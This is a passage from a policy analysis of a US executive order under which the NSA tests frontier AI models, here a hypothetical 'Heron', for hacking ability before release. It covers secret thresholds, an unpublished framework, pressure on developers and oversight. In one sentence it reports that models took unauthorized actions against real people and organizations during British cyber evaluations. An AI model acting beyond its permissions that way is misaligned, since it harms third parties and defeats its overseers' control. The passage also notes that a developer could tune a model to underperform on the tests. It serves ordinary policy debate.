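The real tests and threshold are secret, so assume that the NSA gives Heron 100 hacking tasks and sets the threshold at 60. Heron completes 63. Chance typically moves a score on such a test by about five points, so another set of equally hard tasks might have produced a 57. The order provides no appeal, but a developer that saw the score could ask for a second test. A developer told only that its model was "covered" would not know that the result was close.

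The developer gives the government access on 30 January. Officials can then study Heron for 30 days before the banks and utilities get it, and the public release comes at least a month after that. The order gives the NSA no power to stop either release, even if it concludes that Heron is too dangerous. The developer could strengthen Heron's safeguards, delay, or go ahead, but the Commerce Department might then use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June.

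No one has tested whether a spy could steal Heron. A model's hacking ability does not indicate how well its developer guards it, so even if the review worked perfectly, the developer would learn nothing about the security of its own network.

### The center's old task and its new one

The order does not mention the AI Security Center. It assigns the NSA's work to the director, who may pass it to the center or any other part of the agency.

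The center used to have a stated role in testing models. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden's White House told the NSA, acting through the center, to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" within 120 days. The tests were meant to measure how well models could detect, generate or worsen hacking threats, and how much a misused model could speed up offensive operations.

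The 2024 memorandum also required agencies that tested models to send their results within 30 days to a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), subject to the rules on classified information. The center had to coordinate with the institute, which would run its own unclassified tests and serve as the developers' main contact in the government. If the institute's results had differed sharply from the NSA's, someone outside the intelligence agencies could have asked why.

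President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), names the center but gives it a different task. It gave the NSA's director, "through the AI Security Center," and several other officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI.

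These partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, improving data center security, and providing technical support like that military suppliers receive. They may also include "joint AI red-team exercises," which could mean attacking a model, its developer's network, or both.

The 2026 memorandum is the clearest presidential authority for the center to help test a frontier developer's defenses, but it does not include the protections that Executive Order 14409 promises for models. A company that let the center examine its network would have to negotiate its own terms for confidentiality, limits on use and protection against insiders. The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, but the public can't tell whether the center met it, because the center does not name its partners.

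### The unpublished framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not reveal its contents. The tests and the threshold are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not, so the administration could publish it without declassifying anything.

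The next day, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean." The companies could not scan or photograph the final text, so they rely partly on memory for what it requires.

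The same accounts mention high-security storage for the models, detailed logs of who opens them, and review by officials from several offices. They also mention limits on employees' access during the 30 days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) seems to describe limits on the developer's own employees, which would keep a company from freely using its unreleased model during the review. But the limits could instead apply to government employees, which would be an ordinary precaution against theft. Anyone with the text could probably tell quickly which employees are meant.

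The framework leaves out open-weight models, though The Daily Signal (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding them. Nolan notes that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary program was unlikely to get early access to those anyway. An expert quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and treats limits on Chinese models as a separate dispute.

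The exclusion spares smaller American developers a review that might delay them, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved." Companies that missed the briefing may also stay out of the program because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them shape regulation in their own favor. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s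 New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know about it.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. If Heron's developer had the 100 tasks in advance, it could train Heron to fail a few of them and stay below the threshold. Foreign hackers might also learn from the tasks which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it uses. These reasons do not apply to most of what the 28 groups asked for. A foreign spy would gain little from learning how long a review lasts, how a company can dispute the result, or what happens to its model afterward. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

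The civilian testers may also be publishing less. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the order came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports helped outside researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The reports had also given the public assessments of models from a government body that was not an intelligence agency.

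### Setting the standard and applying it

In the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The objection is partly about error, because no outside experts can catch mistakes. Suppose the director lowers the threshold from 60 to 55 a week before Heron's test. New evidence about hacking might justify the change, or the director might simply want to see Heron, and outsiders could not tell which.

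The NSA has an interest in the result, because a lower threshold gives the government early access to more models and the agency has said it wants access to all of them. Cyber Command's hackers could also use the models. Before his confirmation, General Rudd, who leads both organizations, promised the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) a "strategic balance between the distinct roles" he would hold. He may keep that promise, but a long list of covered models could reflect either caution about hacking or a desire for better hacking tools.

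Liu is also concerned that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets Heron a month early can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar. A rival bank that the government and the developer left out would not know how to qualify. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what the partners do.

CISA's head and the other officials whom the director must consult can object to the decision but cannot overrule it. A developer can compare the label with its own tests, and other testers can study the same models. Nolan reports that in July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the NSA had declared Mythos 5 weak at hacking, that result would have been a reason to doubt the agency's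 judgment.

The comparison is only rough because the British institute counted unauthorized actions after giving the models internet access and turning off some safeguards, while the NSA measures hacking ability against a threshold. Such comparisons could also become rarer if the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

A judgment about a developer's security would be harder to compare with another tester's. Two testers can give the same version of Heron the same tasks, but a network changes every week, and a developer should fix the holes that one tester finds before another arrives. If the center told a company that its defenses were good enough, the company could hire a private firm for a second opinion, but a customer or competitor could not.

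### How voluntary the review is

Mandatory licensing would require a law that Congress has not passed. Just Security argues courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without one. Critics on the left and right nevertheless think the administration has created something close to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June.

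They point mainly to events that month, beginning with the Commerce Department's 12 June order on foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government cited an undisclosed national security concern, which turned out to be about a narrow jailbreak. After private negotiations, it let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

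Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request but did not think such a process "should become the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release by 8 July, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress).

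Conner regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. That is a reasonable inference, since OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after a competitor lost its best models. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, out of concern about misuse or to stay on good terms with a large customer. Neither company had refused a review, and there seems to be no public case of the government punishing a company for doing so. Even so, VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models suggests that the administration's opinion has much more influence than the order's wording implies.

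Anthropic's contract dispute with the Department of War is the best-known case of a developer saying no. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the resulting supply chain designation as "essentially barring it from federal contracts." Anthropic sued, and DiMolfetta reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still in court in September.

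The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and had nothing to do with testing the model or Anthropic's network. It still affects how freely a developer can consent to the center's testing, because the NSA belongs to the department that imposed the penalty. A developer that wants to turn away the center's examiners has to consider how that department treated the last company that refused it something important. The case is also somewhat encouraging, since Anthropic got help from a court and the NSA kept using the company's models.

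The June 2026 memorandum extends the pressure to other companies by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with those that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Under one of those policies, no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. A company that lost its contracts could therefore still receive warnings about foreign hackers, but only if an agency head granted an exception.

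Refusing an examination does not obviously violate any of the memorandum's policies, and a developer without government contracts has little to fear from this clause. The largest developers have more to fear because the government buys their models, controls their exports and reviews their unreleased work. The center could make their consent more meaningful by promising in writing that a refusal would not affect any of these. A company would still find it hard to prove, a year later, that it had lost a contract because it refused.

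### Congress, inspectors and courts

The intelligence committees have the best access of any overseer outside the executive branch. They can ask to see the classified tests and question Rudd in a closed hearing. But two months after the order, Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate committee, was among the five senators still asking the administration for its standards. They asked in their letter whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how a company could rebut or appeal a finding, and how the government would protect confidential business information. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

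Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, so they may soon be able to do more than write letters. From January, their committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Committee members could then learn a great deal, though they could not publish anything classified.

The program's likely overseers do not oppose it. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants spy agencies to have early access and thinks the Commerce Department should also have a role in AI policy, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan goes further, co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led system. She argues that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned."

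The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency followed its own rules. Auditors could, for example, compare the dates of changes to the threshold with the dates of tests. They would find it harder to judge whether 60 was a sensible threshold, because that takes expertise in both AI and hacking. An audit could also stay classified, and an inspector general can recommend that the NSA change a decision but cannot require it.

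The June memorandum makes agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The privacy group EPIC dismisses this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Even if agency heads take the duty seriously, it does not protect a developer's network plans.

Courts can best check the government when it acts openly. Anthropic could challenge its designation because it was public and threatened the company's business. The label on Heron would be harder to challenge. It imposes no penalty by itself, so a judge might find that the developer had suffered no injury, and the government could argue that the evidence was a state secret. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn the restriction.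 Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model briefly.

### If the NSA misused a developer's information

Suppose the center examines the network that holds Heron, and a leaked document later shows that NSA hackers used the examiner's notes to attack a foreign company that runs the same software. The developer could end the partnership, rebuild the defenses described in the notes, and complain to the inspector general and the intelligence committees. It could also sue, but its chances would depend heavily on what it had signed.

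Neither the order nor the memorandum would help the developer, because both rule out enforceable rights. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but only the government can prosecute, and passing notes from one NSA office to another may not count as disclosure. The developer would have a stronger claim for breach of contract. If the agreement allowed the NSA to use the notes only for defense, the developer could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government.

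In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered secret pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The court held that trade secrets could be property under the Constitution, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed or used data it had explicitly promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law didn't promise confidentiality. The order's reference to "appropriate" confidentiality requirements would probably be a weak basis for a claim like Monsanto's.

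A court could award money, but the hackers would still know how the network was built. The developer also has to learn of the misuse before it can sue, and in this example it learned only through a leaked document. It could improve its chances by asking for three terms before the first examiner arrives: a definition of "defense" that excludes breaking into anyone's computers, a duty to report any violation within days, and permission for a company lawyer with a security clearance to inspect the logs showing who opened its file.
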